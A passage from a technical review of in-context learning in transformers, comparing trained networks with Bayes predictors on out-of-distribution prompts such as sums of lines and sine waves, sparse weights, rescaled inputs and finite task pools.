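Kobialka and colleagues prove this with two hypotheses. The true input x and label y are independent draws from N(0, 1). Hypothesis A has the right label distribution but centres the inputs at √(2(t + 1)), where t is any positive number. Hypothesis B has the right input distribution but centres the labels at √(2t).

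| Hypothesis | Divergence for inputs | Divergence for labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | t + 1 | 0 | t + 1 |
| B | 0 | t | t |

B has the smaller total for every t, and the odds in its favour grow on average by a factor of e per example, to about 22,000 to 1 after ten. If t is 50, the posterior comes to predict a label of 10 when the true mean is 0, even though the prior contains a hypothesis that predicts labels perfectly. The error grows without bound as t increases. If the prior treated inputs and labels as independent, it would also include the correct hypothesis, which combines A's label rule with B's input distribution, and the posterior would converge to it.

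This proves that the problem can occur. But the link can also make unlabeled inputs informative, and Kobialka and colleagues do not know whether it hurts or helps the PFNs used in practice.

The link also makes approximation error harder to measure. Under such a prior, the query input is itself evidence about the labelling rule, and the network learns to use it during training. A reference prediction that updates only on the examples is therefore the wrong standard. In one test with two examples per prompt, Kobialka and colleagues found that using such a reference made a PFN's approximation error look about 95 times as large as it was.

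## Lines, sine waves and their sums: functions absent from the training mixture

A prior can contain two kinds of function without containing their sum. Sums therefore test whether a network can combine what it learned in training or can only choose between familiar kinds of function. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found that transformers are good at choosing the right kind of function but bad at combining kinds. Müller and colleagues replied with a network that does predict a kind of sum, and showed that the exact posterior for its prior predicts the same sum.

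### A line plus a cosine

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained the 12-layer architecture of Garg and colleagues for a million steps, with 1,024 new prompts per step. In the experiments with sums, the inputs are single numbers drawn from N(0, 1) and the labels have no noise. The lines have the form βx, so they all pass through the origin. The waves are β cos(2πωx), with a Gaussian amplitude β and a random frequency ω with mean 1. They trained one network on lines, one on cosines, and one on an equal mixture in which each prompt used either a line or a cosine.

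The network trained on the mixture predicts well on lines and on cosines. The test functions are weighted averages of the two, such as half a line plus half a cosine. When one part dominates, the predictions are reasonable and look like a function of that kind. When both parts have substantial weight, the predictions are erratic and do not follow the examples. The evidence is plots for individual prompts, without average errors, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often or how badly.

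The Bayes predictor cannot serve as a benchmark for these prompts. Two examples from a sum rule out every line through the origin, and a third rules out every cosine, so from then on the prompt has no density under the noiseless prior. This holds even if the cosine makes up only 1% of the function. The exact posterior therefore cannot explain why transformers fail on balanced sums but succeed on lopsided ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with label noise, which would make the posterior well defined, but they do not compute it.

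In a simpler version of the test, Naim and colleagues trained a network on constants a and on lines bx, but never on a sum of the two. On sums a + bx with coefficients in the training range, its squared error was 0.11, a quarter of the output variance. A network trained on the sums had an error of 0.000009. Training on several fixed proportions of constant to slope reduced the error from 0.11 to 0.01.

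Transformers sometimes succeed on functions absent from training. The networks of Kwon and colleagues handled mixtures of three cosines after training only on multiples of each one. Those cosines had fixed frequencies, so the network had to estimate only three coefficients, whereas the networks of Yadlowsky and colleagues also had to find the frequency. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because constants and slopes involve only two coefficients and Naim and colleagues still found a large error.

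### A sine wave with a slope

The prior of Müller and colleagues also mixes lines and waves, but its waves vary much less. The lines have slopes and heights between −1 and 1. The waves are 0.2 sin(3πx + φ) and differ only in the offset φ, which takes about 100 values. Each wave completes one and a half cycles over the input range. The inputs and label noise are the same as in the step-function experiments. When the examples came from a slightly sloped sine wave, the trained PFN and the exact posterior both predicted a slightly sloped sine wave.

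As with the smooth predictions from step functions, the shape comes from averaging hypotheses. If the sine waves have total weight q and the lines have 1 − q, the prediction is roughly

q × (sine wave) + (1 − q) × (line)

The posterior mean has both a wave and a slope, although no hypothesis in the prior has both. It therefore has the same general shape as the true function, the sum of the sine wave and the line, but it is inaccurate because it shrinks both parts. With q = 0.9, for example, it keeps about 90% of the wave but only 10% of the slope.

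The prediction also remains an average of a line and a sine wave only while the posterior gives both substantial weight. Suppose the true function is a sine wave plus a line that rises by s across the range and is zero in the middle. The sine wave alone then has a mean squared error of s²/12, and the best line alone has an error of about 0.019, so the two fit equally well when s is about 0.48. At s = 0.3 the sine wave fits better, and each example multiplies its odds against the line by about 1.8 on average. Twenty examples multiply the odds by about 100,000, which removes nearly all of the slope from the prediction.

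Müller and colleagues observed this decline. With more examples, the exact posterior's prediction of the sloped wave went from good to worse, as expected when a posterior converges to the closest hypothesis. The trained network, however, kept predicting a sloped wave. The prompts were no longer than those in training, so unfamiliar length cannot explain the difference. Müller and colleagues correctly count this as an error in approximating the posterior, but it also keeps the prediction closer in shape to the true function.

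As the slope increases, the network also departs from the posterior by predicting a larger wave. The eight best networks from a search over sizes and training settings all did this. Müller and colleagues suspect a bias in the architecture, since separately trained networks made the same mistake. Longer training brought the predictions closer to the posterior, with diminishing returns.

### How far the two papers conflict

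Müller and colleagues present the sloped wave as something that Yadlowsky and colleagues had thought impossible. The experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Yadlowsky and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | N(0, 1) | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Lines | Through the origin, Gaussian slope | Slope and height between −1 and 1 |
| Waves | Random amplitude and frequency, no offset | One amplitude and frequency, about 100 offsets |
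| Label noise | None in the main results | Standard deviation 0.1 |
| Network | 12-layer decoder with position encodings | 4- or 8-layer encoder that ignores the order of examples |
| Training prompts | About 1 billion | 3 to 26 million |
| Sums tested | From mostly line to mostly cosine | Mainly sine waves with a slight slope |

A slightly sloped sine wave is a sum in which one part dominates, and Yadlowsky and colleagues also found reasonable predictions for such sums, so the observations are compatible. Both groups agree that transformers have no special ability to predict functions outside their training data. Müller and colleagues add that the training data can define a posterior whose mean is a new kind of function, so a network that merely approximates this posterior will sometimes produce such a function.

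Noise probably accounts for much of the difference on more balanced sums. In Müller and colleagues' setup, the waves have a variance of 0.02 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, so it takes several examples to distinguish a wave from a line, and the posterior averages the two until then. Without noise, three examples are enough to rule out both a line and a wave.

The random frequency may matter too. A few points from a sum can lie close to several cosines with very different frequencies. If the prior allowed for a little noise, its exact posterior might switch between these cosines as examples arrived, which could make its predictions look erratic too. Training the decoder of Yadlowsky and colleagues on the prior of Müller and colleagues would show whether the prior or the architecture causes the difference.

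### Unfamiliar frequencies

In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues trained a network only on the sine waves. They gave it examples from a wave that completes one cycle over the range, while the training waves complete one and a half. The network predicted a nearly flat line, as did the exact posterior. No training function is flat, but waves with different offsets cancel out when the posterior gives them similar weights.

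The definition of the prior implies that this prediction is flat only when there are few examples. If the test wave is 0.2 sin(2πx), the best-fitting offset has a mean squared error of 0.0196 and the worst has 0.060, so the log odds of the best over the worst grow by about 2 per example. By 20 examples, the exact posterior should have settled near the best offset and should predict a wave of the training frequency, though the error of that wave would be barely lower than the 0.020 of a flat line.

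Yadlowsky and colleagues draw the frequency ω from a Gamma(6, 1/6) distribution, which covers every positive frequency and has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.41. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 have a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the network trained only on cosines received about 20 of them in a billion prompts, nearly all above 5. It predicted well at moderately rare frequencies but failed at extreme ones. The network trained on both lines and cosines behaved similarly.

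The breakdown is an approximation error, because three noiseless examples determine both the amplitude and the frequency, however rare the frequency is, and the Bayes predictor is then exact. Finding the frequency is much harder in practice. Between x = −2 and x = 2, a cosine of frequency 5 completes 20 cycles, so a prompt with a few dozen examples contains only one or two per cycle, and nearby examples are little help in predicting the value at the query.

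*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* cites earlier theoretical work showing that transformers generalise from one set of functions to another only if the two have similar Lipschitz constants, which limit how steep a function can be. A cosine of frequency 5 has a Lipschitz constant five times that of a cosine of frequency 1 with the same amplitude.

### Sparse and dense weight vectors

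Yadlowsky and colleagues found a similar pattern among linear functions in 20 dimensions. Dense functions have 20 Gaussian weights, while sparse ones have two non-zero weights in random positions. They scaled both kinds to the same output variance. A network trained on an equal mixture did about as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone. But the networks trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

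The dense-trained network's poor result is correct under its prior. A Gaussian prior gives positive density to sparse vectors, and its Bayes predictor is minimum-norm least squares, which has a normalised error of 0.2 after 16 examples regardless of how many weights are zero. A method that exploits sparsity could do much better, but dense training provides no information that the weights are sparse. The sparse prior contains no dense vectors, so its Bayes predictor is undefined from the third example on, when no pair of weights fits the labels of a dense function.

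The paper also tests the mixed network on functions with intermediate numbers of non-zero weights. With about four, its predictions lay between those of the two specialised networks. Under the noiseless mixture, three examples rule out every two-weight function and leave only the dense hypotheses, so the exact Bayes predictor would match the dense specialist. The network instead shifts gradually from one specialist's predictions to the other's, as a posterior that allowed for label noise might. This did not make it less accurate than the specialists.

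Yadlowsky and colleagues call the mixed network's choices nearly optimal because it matches the specialists, which in turn match standard methods. The standard method for sparse functions is the Lasso, a linear fit with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, but the Lasso is not the Bayes predictor. Garg and colleagues trained a network on functions with three non-zero weights out of 20. Its error was 0.58 after five examples and 0.09 after ten, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for the Lasso. Checking all 1,140 possible sets of three weights would give the exact answer after four examples. Mixing the two kinds of function in training therefore adds little error, but the specialists are far from optimal on short prompts.

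### Linear functions given to a network trained on ReLU networks

Not all transfer between function classes fails. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts whose labels came from small random neural networks and tested it on linear functions. Each of these small networks has 20 inputs and 100 hidden units, and computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

A ReLU is the function max(0, z). The vectors wᵢ come from N(0, I), and the output weights αᵢ have mean zero and variance 0.02. On linear functions, the transformer's error was 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100. Garg and colleagues fitted a two-layer ReLU network to the examples in each prompt by gradient descent, and its errors at the same points were 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003.

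Yadlowsky and colleagues saw the same kind of improvement in their own ReLU-trained transformer, and suggest that ReLU networks can approximate linear functions locally. ReLU networks can also represent linear functions exactly everywhere, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Two hidden units with opposite weights are enough for any linear function, and the other 98 can have output weights of zero. Linear functions are therefore in the support of the ReLU prior, even though a random draw never produces one exactly.

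Typical functions from this prior are also close to linear. Each ReLU is the sum of a linear and a symmetric part, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. For Gaussian inputs, on average, half of the mean squared output comes from the linear parts, 32% from a constant, and 18% from curvature that a linear function plus a constant cannot fit. A transformer trained on this prior therefore has to learn something close to linear regression to predict well.

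The curvature also explains why the error falls more slowly than that of least squares. If a predictor treats the curvature as label noise with a variance of 3.6, and the linear weights have a prior variance of 0.5, the result is ridge regression with a penalty of about 7.3. The table shows a random-matrix approximation of this predictor's error on exactly linear functions, ignoring the constant.

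| Examples | Transformer trained on ReLU networks | ReLU network fitted to the prompt | Ridge, penalty 7.3 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0 |

The ridge errors are close to the transformer's, so the slower fall in its error is roughly what we would expect from its prior. Under that prior, an exact linear fit would be overconfident, because part of each label normally comes from curvature. On ReLU networks, the transformer's error after 100 examples is 0.17, much higher than on linear functions. A perfect fit of only the linear and constant parts would leave an error of 0.18, so the transformer captures some of the curvature but not much.

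### Whole classes of unfamiliar functions

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate transformer on each of three classes of function with 20 inputs: linear functions, weighted sums of the squared inputs, and two-layer ReLU networks. They tested each transformer on all three classes, with up to 100 examples. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a model of the transformer's training class to each prompt, such as a linear model for the transformer trained on linear functions.

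Wang and colleagues report that each transformer's error was near zero on the function class it trained on. On the other classes, its error approached that of the fitted model from its training class as examples were added. They conclude that a transformer finds a near-optimal solution within its training class and does not learn new classes from the prompt.

Similar errors are weak evidence for this conclusion when both methods do badly. A weighted sum of squared Gaussian inputs is uncorrelated with any linear function of those inputs, so the best linear prediction is zero, with a normalised error of 1. If the labels acted like independent noise, least squares would have an error of 1 + 20/(k − 21) after k > 21 examples, or 1.25 after 100. A network that always predicted zero would have almost the same error.

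On unfamiliar function classes, error peaked at 20 examples for both the transformer trained on linear functions and the one trained on squares. Like the peak with noisy labels, this suggests something close to a least-squares fit, since a network that simply shrank its predictions towards zero would have no peak.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of linear functions in training, from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The largest number is far above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for handling new weight vectors, but increasing the number did not improve predictions on squares or ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues say this refutes the earlier finding, but Raventós and colleagues tested only new linear functions. Training on more linear functions covers that class better but provides no information about squares.

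A network trained on all three classes at once learned to select among them. On each of four new classes, its error was close to that of the best single-class network. One of these classes adds a linear function to a weighted sum of squares, much like the line-plus-cosine test. The squares contribute three quarters of the mean squared output, and a joint fit of all 40 weights would be exact after 40 examples. The mixed network had trained on both parts separately, but on their sum it was not clearly better than the best single-class network.

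To explain the selection, Wang and colleagues analyse a prior made up of several clusters of linear tasks. They prove that, under some conditions on the prompt, a cluster whose typical function has a lower error on the examples gains weight relative to the others. If the clusters also have different input distributions, those closest to the test inputs gain weight as well. The theorem describes the ideal predictor for this prior, whatever the architecture, but it does not show that a trained transformer computes these weights.

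In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues tested new labels separately from new rules. Each label was a vector from a fixed list, and its position in the list depended on w·x plus a shift that was constant within a prompt. Transformers trained on a wider range of shifts became better at predicting label vectors that were absent from training. When w·x was replaced with a weighted sum of squares, the wider range no longer helped, although the prompts still contained the label vectors. The network can copy an unfamiliar label from a similar example only if it can tell which examples are similar, and it relies on the function class from training to do so.

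Theory of in-context nonlinear regression does not yet settle what should happen outside the training class. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer whose early layers compute the powers 1, x, x² and so on up to a chosen degree. A final layer of linear attention uses a stored inverse covariance matrix to approximate a least-squares fit to these powers. The same construction works with splines, which are polynomials joined end to end.

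Hsu and colleagues' error bound includes a term proportional to δ², where δ is an upper limit on the largest gap between a target function and the nearest polynomial of the chosen degree. This term does not shrink with more examples. The bound suggests that functions slightly outside the polynomial class should cause only slightly larger errors. But for degree 4 and inputs uniform between −1 and 1, it multiplies δ² by more than two million, so it is informative only for functions extremely close to a polynomial. The theorem also assumes that training and test functions come from the same distribution, and in their main experiments they train and test on polynomials of degree 4.

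## Whether failure outside the prior counts against the Bayesian account

Many of the failures described so far happened on prompts that the training prior makes impossible or extremely rare. Müller and colleagues argue that a trained in-context learner is best understood as approximating the posterior under its training prior. Whether the failures count against this view depends on what it implies about such prompts, and it implies less than it may seem to.

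### What a perfect training run would determine

The expected squared error is the sum of a part that no model can remove and the average squared gap between the model and the Bayes predictor. A model that minimises the training loss therefore equals the Bayes predictor, except possibly on a set of prompts with total probability zero. Tong and colleagues derive the equivalent result for models that output probabilities and train on log loss, and add that the training loss "places no restriction" on predictions for a prompt of probability zero.

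For example, under the noiseless prior in 20 dimensions, a function could return the least-squares prediction whenever some weight vector fits all the labels, and 1,000 otherwise. This function would minimise the training loss exactly, yet fail on almost every long prompt with noisy labels. Failure on those prompts is therefore not evidence against the Bayesian claim, nor is the good performance of Garg and colleagues' network on them evidence for it.

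The claim has more content for rare prompts inside the prior's support. Transformers compute continuous functions, and two continuous functions that agree almost everywhere under the prior also agree on its whole support. With Gaussian weights and noisy labels, the support includes every prompt and the Bayes predictor is ridge regression, which is continuous, so a perfectly trained transformer would match ridge regression even on tripled inputs. Real networks are not perfectly trained, so their behaviour on rare prompts depends on how quickly small errors grow away from common prompts.

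### What the architecture adds

A transformer still produces an output for an impossible prompt, so something other than the training data must determine that output. Tong and colleagues study this for prompts with an instruction, N examples and a query. In their theory, the set of training tasks is finite, and an instruction is unsupported for a task if training never paired the two. For example, a user of Indian English might write "revert" to mean "reply" when the training data pairs the word only with undoing changes.

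Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the instruction under each rival task relative to the intended one. Training does not provide a usable value for this ratio when the instruction is unsupported, so Tong and colleagues choose one. They represent instructions as vectors, draw a line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one, and extend the logarithm of the ratio smoothly along it. They stress that this extension comes from the architecture, not the training distribution.

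Once the extension is fixed, the Bayesian prediction provably approaches the correct one exponentially fast as the number of examples, N, grows. A single unsupported instruction shifts the odds by a fixed amount, while each example adds evidence for the right task. If every example has its own unsupported instruction, the shifts accumulate too, and the prediction converges only if the evidence grows faster than they do. The trained model's error bound also includes the distance between the model's prediction and the extended Bayesian one, which more examples do not necessarily reduce.

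The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the shift is finite. If undoing could also have produced the examples, Bayes' rule is well defined for "revert" and gives replying a probability of zero. The finite extension replaces that zero with a penalty that examples can outweigh.

Smoothness alone does not make a network follow the extension. Tong and colleagues point out that a polynomial can be zero at every supported instruction and one at an unsupported instruction. Adding a large multiple of it to a model's output would change only predictions that training does not constrain. Continuous regression inputs help in theory, because two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, but in practice even a tiny error removes this guarantee. Adding 10⁻⁶x²⁰ to a perfect predictor trained on inputs between −1 and 1 raises its squared error by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, but moves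 its prediction at x = 3 by about 3,500.

Tong and colleagues compared the network with the extension in a small experiment on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication. They trained five transformers and gradually moved the instruction away from a supported one. The table shows the largest difference between network and extension in the probability of any answer along the way, averaged over the five networks. A distance of 1 is the typical separation between supported instructions.

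| Distance | Difference, 1 example | Difference, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

At the shortest distance, most of the difference is already present at the supported instruction. From a distance of 1 onward, the difference is large and grows with more examples. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the boundedness that Tong and colleagues emphasise would hold for any pair of predictions. In this experiment, the extension produced by the architecture resembles the Bayesian one only close to the training instructions.

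The language model Qwen3-235B was also tested on sums of three-digit numbers written with the wrong operator. When every example used ×, the probabilities of the correct digits settled as the number of examples rose to 50. When the operator varied between examples, they kept fluctuating. This fits the theory qualitatively, but the test used a single query, and nobody can check that such prompts had zero probability in the model's training.

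A task missing from training has zero posterior probability, however many examples the prompt contains. Tong and colleagues prove that a model can still carry out such a task if someone supplies a plan whose steps are all supported by the training prior, though the errors of the steps add up. They tested this by training Llama 3.2-3B on the parts of seven-digit addition. A plan made of practised operations gave steadier probabilities from step to step than a plan that required unpractised seven-digit additions. The latter plan did worse than answering directly.

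In some cases we know exactly how the architecture extrapolates beyond its training prompts. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, consider transformers trained on prompts of one length, n, and tested on longer ones. Without position encodings or masking, softmax attention depends on the proportions of different examples in a prompt, not their number. The network therefore treats 2n examples like n examples in the same proportions. This amounts to taking the square root of the likelihood before applying Bayes' rule, which in ridge regression would double the penalty. The resulting prediction is sensible but too cautious for the amount of data.

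### Why rare prompts have little protection

Let Δ be the gap between the model's prediction and the Bayes predictor's, let P be the training distribution of prompts with density p, and let Q be the test distribution with density q. Weighting training prompts by q/p and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_Q[Δ²] = E_P[(q/p) Δ²] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_P[Δ⁴])

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the ratio q/p under the training distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and when it is large, a small training gap guarantees little at test time.

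If the only change is multiplying Gaussian inputs by c, the label terms cancel from q/p. Each input coordinate then contributes a factor of 1/(c√(2 − c²)) to 1 + χ², which is infinite once c reaches √2. A full prompt in the standard setup has 41 inputs of 20 dimensions, or 820 coordinates.

| Factor c on the inputs | 1 + χ² | Multiplier on √E_P[Δ⁴] |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.05 | 76 | 8.7 |
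| 1.1 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 1.2 | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| √2 or more | infinite | infinite |

The bound is already nearly useless when inputs are 10% larger than in training, and the tests go much further, using factors of 2 and 3. Halving the inputs keeps χ² finite but makes it about 10¹⁴⁷.

The bound is loose, but a direct calculation leads to a similar conclusion. The squared inputs in a training prompt add up to 820 on average, compared with 992 when the inputs are 10% larger. About half of the enlarged prompts exceed 992, but only about one training prompt in 30,000 does. A model could do no better than always predicting zero on prompts above 992, and this would add only about 0.00003 to its average normalised error during training. For comparison, the error of Garg and colleagues' network after 40 examples is 0.0006. When the inputs are 20% larger, the share of training prompts above the corresponding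 average is below 10⁻¹⁴, so 32 million prompts would almost certainly include none.

Networks probably remain accurate at a factor of 1.1 because their predictions change smoothly enough, but this smoothness is a property of the network and does not follow from low training loss.

Scaling the weights changes far fewer quantities than scaling the inputs. Multiplying 20 Gaussian weights by 1.1 gives a 1 + χ² of at most 1.6, however many examples the prompt contains. At a factor of 1/3, the limit for weights is about 6 × 10⁶, while the value for inputs is about 10²⁷⁸. Errors are much larger on rescaled inputs than on rescaled weights, which is consistent with these figures, but upper bounds cannot establish the cause.

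### Theorems that assume a nearby test distribution

Recent guarantees for shifted prompts deal with this problem by assuming that χ² is limited. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* bounds the error on new tasks by a sum of two terms. If the regression functions and the predictions lie between −R and R, and ε is the model's excess training loss over the Bayes predictor, one term is

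4R √((1 + χ²) ε)

The other term is twice the Bayes predictor's squared error on the test tasks. For the priors in the paper, this error shrinks at the best possible rate as examples are added, for every task in their support. Only the term with ε depends on the size of the shift, so a large enough network with enough training can make the shift harmless.

The χ² in this theorem compares distributions over tasks, and a task includes the distribution of its inputs. Since training uses only one input distribution, rescaling every input produces tasks absent from training, which makes χ² infinite. For shifts that the theorem does cover, the network and the number of training prompts must grow with the permitted χ², by an amount the theorem does not specify. The paper lists large shifts and changes of support among the cases where further training may help.

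In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also assume that χ² stays bounded. Their transformer reads a dataset and estimates a quantity such as the average effect of a treatment, together with a confidence region. They prove that, for all but a vanishing share of test populations, the estimates are as precise as statistical theory allows. A guarantee for one fixed population that covers every near-minimiser of the training loss needs a number of training datasets exponential in the complexity of the prior. As with rare prompts, the difficulty is that a model can be wrong about a small enough part of the prior without raising its training loss much.

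The bound of Wakayama and Suzuki uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. Enlarging every input by 10% moves each one by only a tenth of its length, so the distance stays modest where χ² becomes very large. But the bound depends on how sharply the network and the Bayes predictor respond to changes in the prompt. It also requires the Bayes predictor to vary smoothly, and minimum-norm least squares does not. When two example inputs are nearly parallel, a tiny change in one of them can change the prediction by an arbitrarily large amount. Neither approach therefore covers the rescaling tests in the standard setup.

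### The hard case for all three accounts

If failures outside the prior are such weak evidence about the Bayesian account, a better test is a case in which a network departs from the Bayes predictor on ordinary training prompts. Raventós and colleagues provide such a case, which bears on the Bayesian account and two rivals. In one rival account, the network runs a general algorithm such as least squares. In the other, proposed by Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, it interpolates between stored training data.

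The training pool is finite and the labels are noisy, so the Bayes predictor for that pool is defined for every prompt. At the threshold of about 2¹⁵ weight vectors in eight dimensions, the pool is still sparse. The pool vector closest to a typical new one is about 0.9 away, roughly a third of a typical vector's length. For two pool vectors that far apart, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the correct one by about five. After 15 examples, the finite-pool predictor has therefore nearly identified the training vector, while ridge regression still has a normalised error of about 0.04. The transformer still predicts like ridge regression, even though this gives a higher training loss.

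This gap contradicts the claim that training produces the Bayes predictor for the training distribution, at least for networks of realistic size. Rare prompts cannot explain the gap, since it appears on tasks from the training pool.

A defender of the claim could reply that the networks need more training. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size, and separately doubled the number of steps. The extra data generally moved the predictions towards the finite-pool predictor when the pool was smaller than the threshold, but not when it was larger. In smaller networks the threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors, and training four times as long did not move it. With small pools, these networks first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the finite-pool predictor. The time at which they turned back grew roughly as the square root of the pool's size.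 With pools larger than 2¹⁰ vectors, they had not turned back after two million steps, although that trend predicts that they would have done so by then. A much later reversal remains possible, because every run was finite.

Another reply is that the network stores the pool only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each pool vector with a small Gaussian centered on it and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate pool sizes, the transformer still did better on new tasks than the resulting Bayes predictor.

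The same experiments make it unlikely that the transformer interpolates between similar stored tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested transformers on weight vectors along a path between two pool vectors. With 32 vectors in the pool, the transformer did badly halfway along the path, as the finite-pool predictor does. With 2¹⁵ vectors, it did as well there as ridge regression.

Raising the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and 32 raised the threshold only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, whereas the number of weight vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. In 32 dimensions, a typical weight vector has length 5.7, and a typical new one is about 4 away from the closest of a million vectors in the training pool. The transformer's predictions still stayed close to those of ridge regression. Interpolation remains plausible for functions of a single variable, where training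 tasks lie close together and where Müller and colleagues saw predictions fall back on the nearest examples.

The algorithm a network learns depends on the prior. When Raventós and colleagues drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which produces more weights near zero and more large ones than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold learned the best predictor for Laplace weights, which is not ridge regression. The Gaussian result alone seems to fit a general algorithm better, since ridge regression is one, but we would expect a network that had simply learned a standard regression method to use it for Laplace weights too.

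The best-supported account is a modified Bayesian one, in which the network approximates the posterior for the distribution that generated the pool. The training loss cannot explain why it does so, because the finite-pool predictor has a lower loss. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the cause is implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour some solutions without being explicitly designed to. Consistent with this, penalising large parameters lowered the threshold, and enlarging the small networks raised it. The modified account is therefore incomplete without a theory of which prior a given architecture and training procedure will produce.

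A network can succeed on new tasks while still following Bayes' rule. Cannella and colleagues show this for a problem in which n counts come from Poisson distributions with different means, and the means come from an unknown distribution G on a bounded interval. The aim is to estimate the means almost as well as someone who knows G. Each training prompt uses a random G that allows only on the order of log n / log log n possible means. The exact Bayes predictor for this prior still adapts to every G on the interval, including continuous ones that training never produces. Its squared error exceeds that of someone who knows G by at most a constant times log³n / (n (log log n)²).

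This works because the prior gives enough probability to distributions that produce nearly the same counts as the true one. The posterior then concentrates on good approximations to the truth. The finite pool used by Raventós and colleagues lacks such approximations, so the exact posterior over that pool cannot explain the network's success.

### Recovering the network's own posterior

Comparing mean predictions alone can fail to distinguish different posteriors. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* illustrates this with two weights and one example, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that expects some weights to be near zero, the posterior has a different shape but the same mean. For the query (1, −1), both priors therefore give a mean prediction of 0, but the predictive distribution has a single peak at 0 under the Gaussian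 prior and a peak on each side of 0 under the other.

The paper instead uses the network to generate data. Starting from a prompt, the procedure draws a random input, samples a label from the network's output distribution, adds the pair to the prompt and continues until the sequence is complete. A least-squares fit to that sequence gives one weight vector. Repeating the whole procedure from the same prompt gives a sample of weight vectors from the posterior implied by the network's predictions, and starting from an empty prompt gives a sample from the implied prior. The method requires a network that outputs a distribution, so it does not apply to networks trained only to predict a number.

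For a network trained on eight weight vectors, the implied prior matched that pool. The implied posterior matched the exact one on prompts from the pool, but on prompts from new weight vectors it matched neither the finite-pool posterior nor the Gaussian one. The network may actually depart from both on these prompts, or the method may give misleading samples. The method assumes that the order of the generated examples eventually stops mattering. This holds for an exact posterior, but nobody has verified it for these networks.

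With larger pools, the implied posterior moved from the finite pool towards the Gaussian, as the predictions of Raventós and colleagues' networks did. With a pool of 32 vectors, it approached the Gaussian posterior early in training and later moved back towards the pool. The change with pool size therefore extends beyond average predictions. In a separate task of predicting draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball, the shift appeared in the implied posterior but not in the predictions at the prompt length tested.

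### Observations that would separate the accounts

Changing the prior on the weights while keeping the inputs fixed tests whether the transformer computes a posterior or runs a fixed algorithm, and the Laplace result already favours a posterior. The failures on rescaled inputs and on directions missing from training are less decisive, because an approximate algorithm tuned to the training inputs could fail in the same way.

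A bounded prior with noisy labels would give a clearer comparison. If the true test weight lies outside the bounds, the ridge regression estimate approaches it with more examples, while the exact posterior mean approaches the nearest bound, as in the worked example with one weight. Interpolation between stored tasks would also stop near that bound, but there is no obvious reason for it to approach the bound at the rate set by the noise variance. Training several networks at different noise levels and measuring how quickly their estimates change with each example would therefore distinguish ridge regression, the exact posterior mean and interpolation. The existing tests on bounded coefficients used noiseless labels, for which the posterior does not exist.

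If a network outputs a distribution, the spread of the posterior it implies can help test the Bayesian account even when the mean cannot. Under a Gaussian prior with unit variance, the posterior covariance of the weights is σ²(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹, where σ² is the noise variance, so a Bayesian network should be least certain about directions that the examples barely cover. A network that had learned only the ridge formula for its mean prediction could match the Bayesian mean without matching this pattern of uncertainty.

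To test the role of the architecture, researchers could train several architectures, with multiple runs of each, on the same noisy prior until all the networks are equally close to the Bayes predictor on ordinary prompts. They could then compare the networks on inputs scaled by factors between 1 and 2. If networks with the same architecture agree with each other but differ from the rest, the architecture determines how they extrapolate. If even networks with the same architecture disagree, chance differences between training runs matter more, as they did for the doubled inputs of Garg and colleagues. Because the Bayes predictor is defined at every scale under this prior, the experiment would also show how far beyond the training scale each architecture continues to match it.
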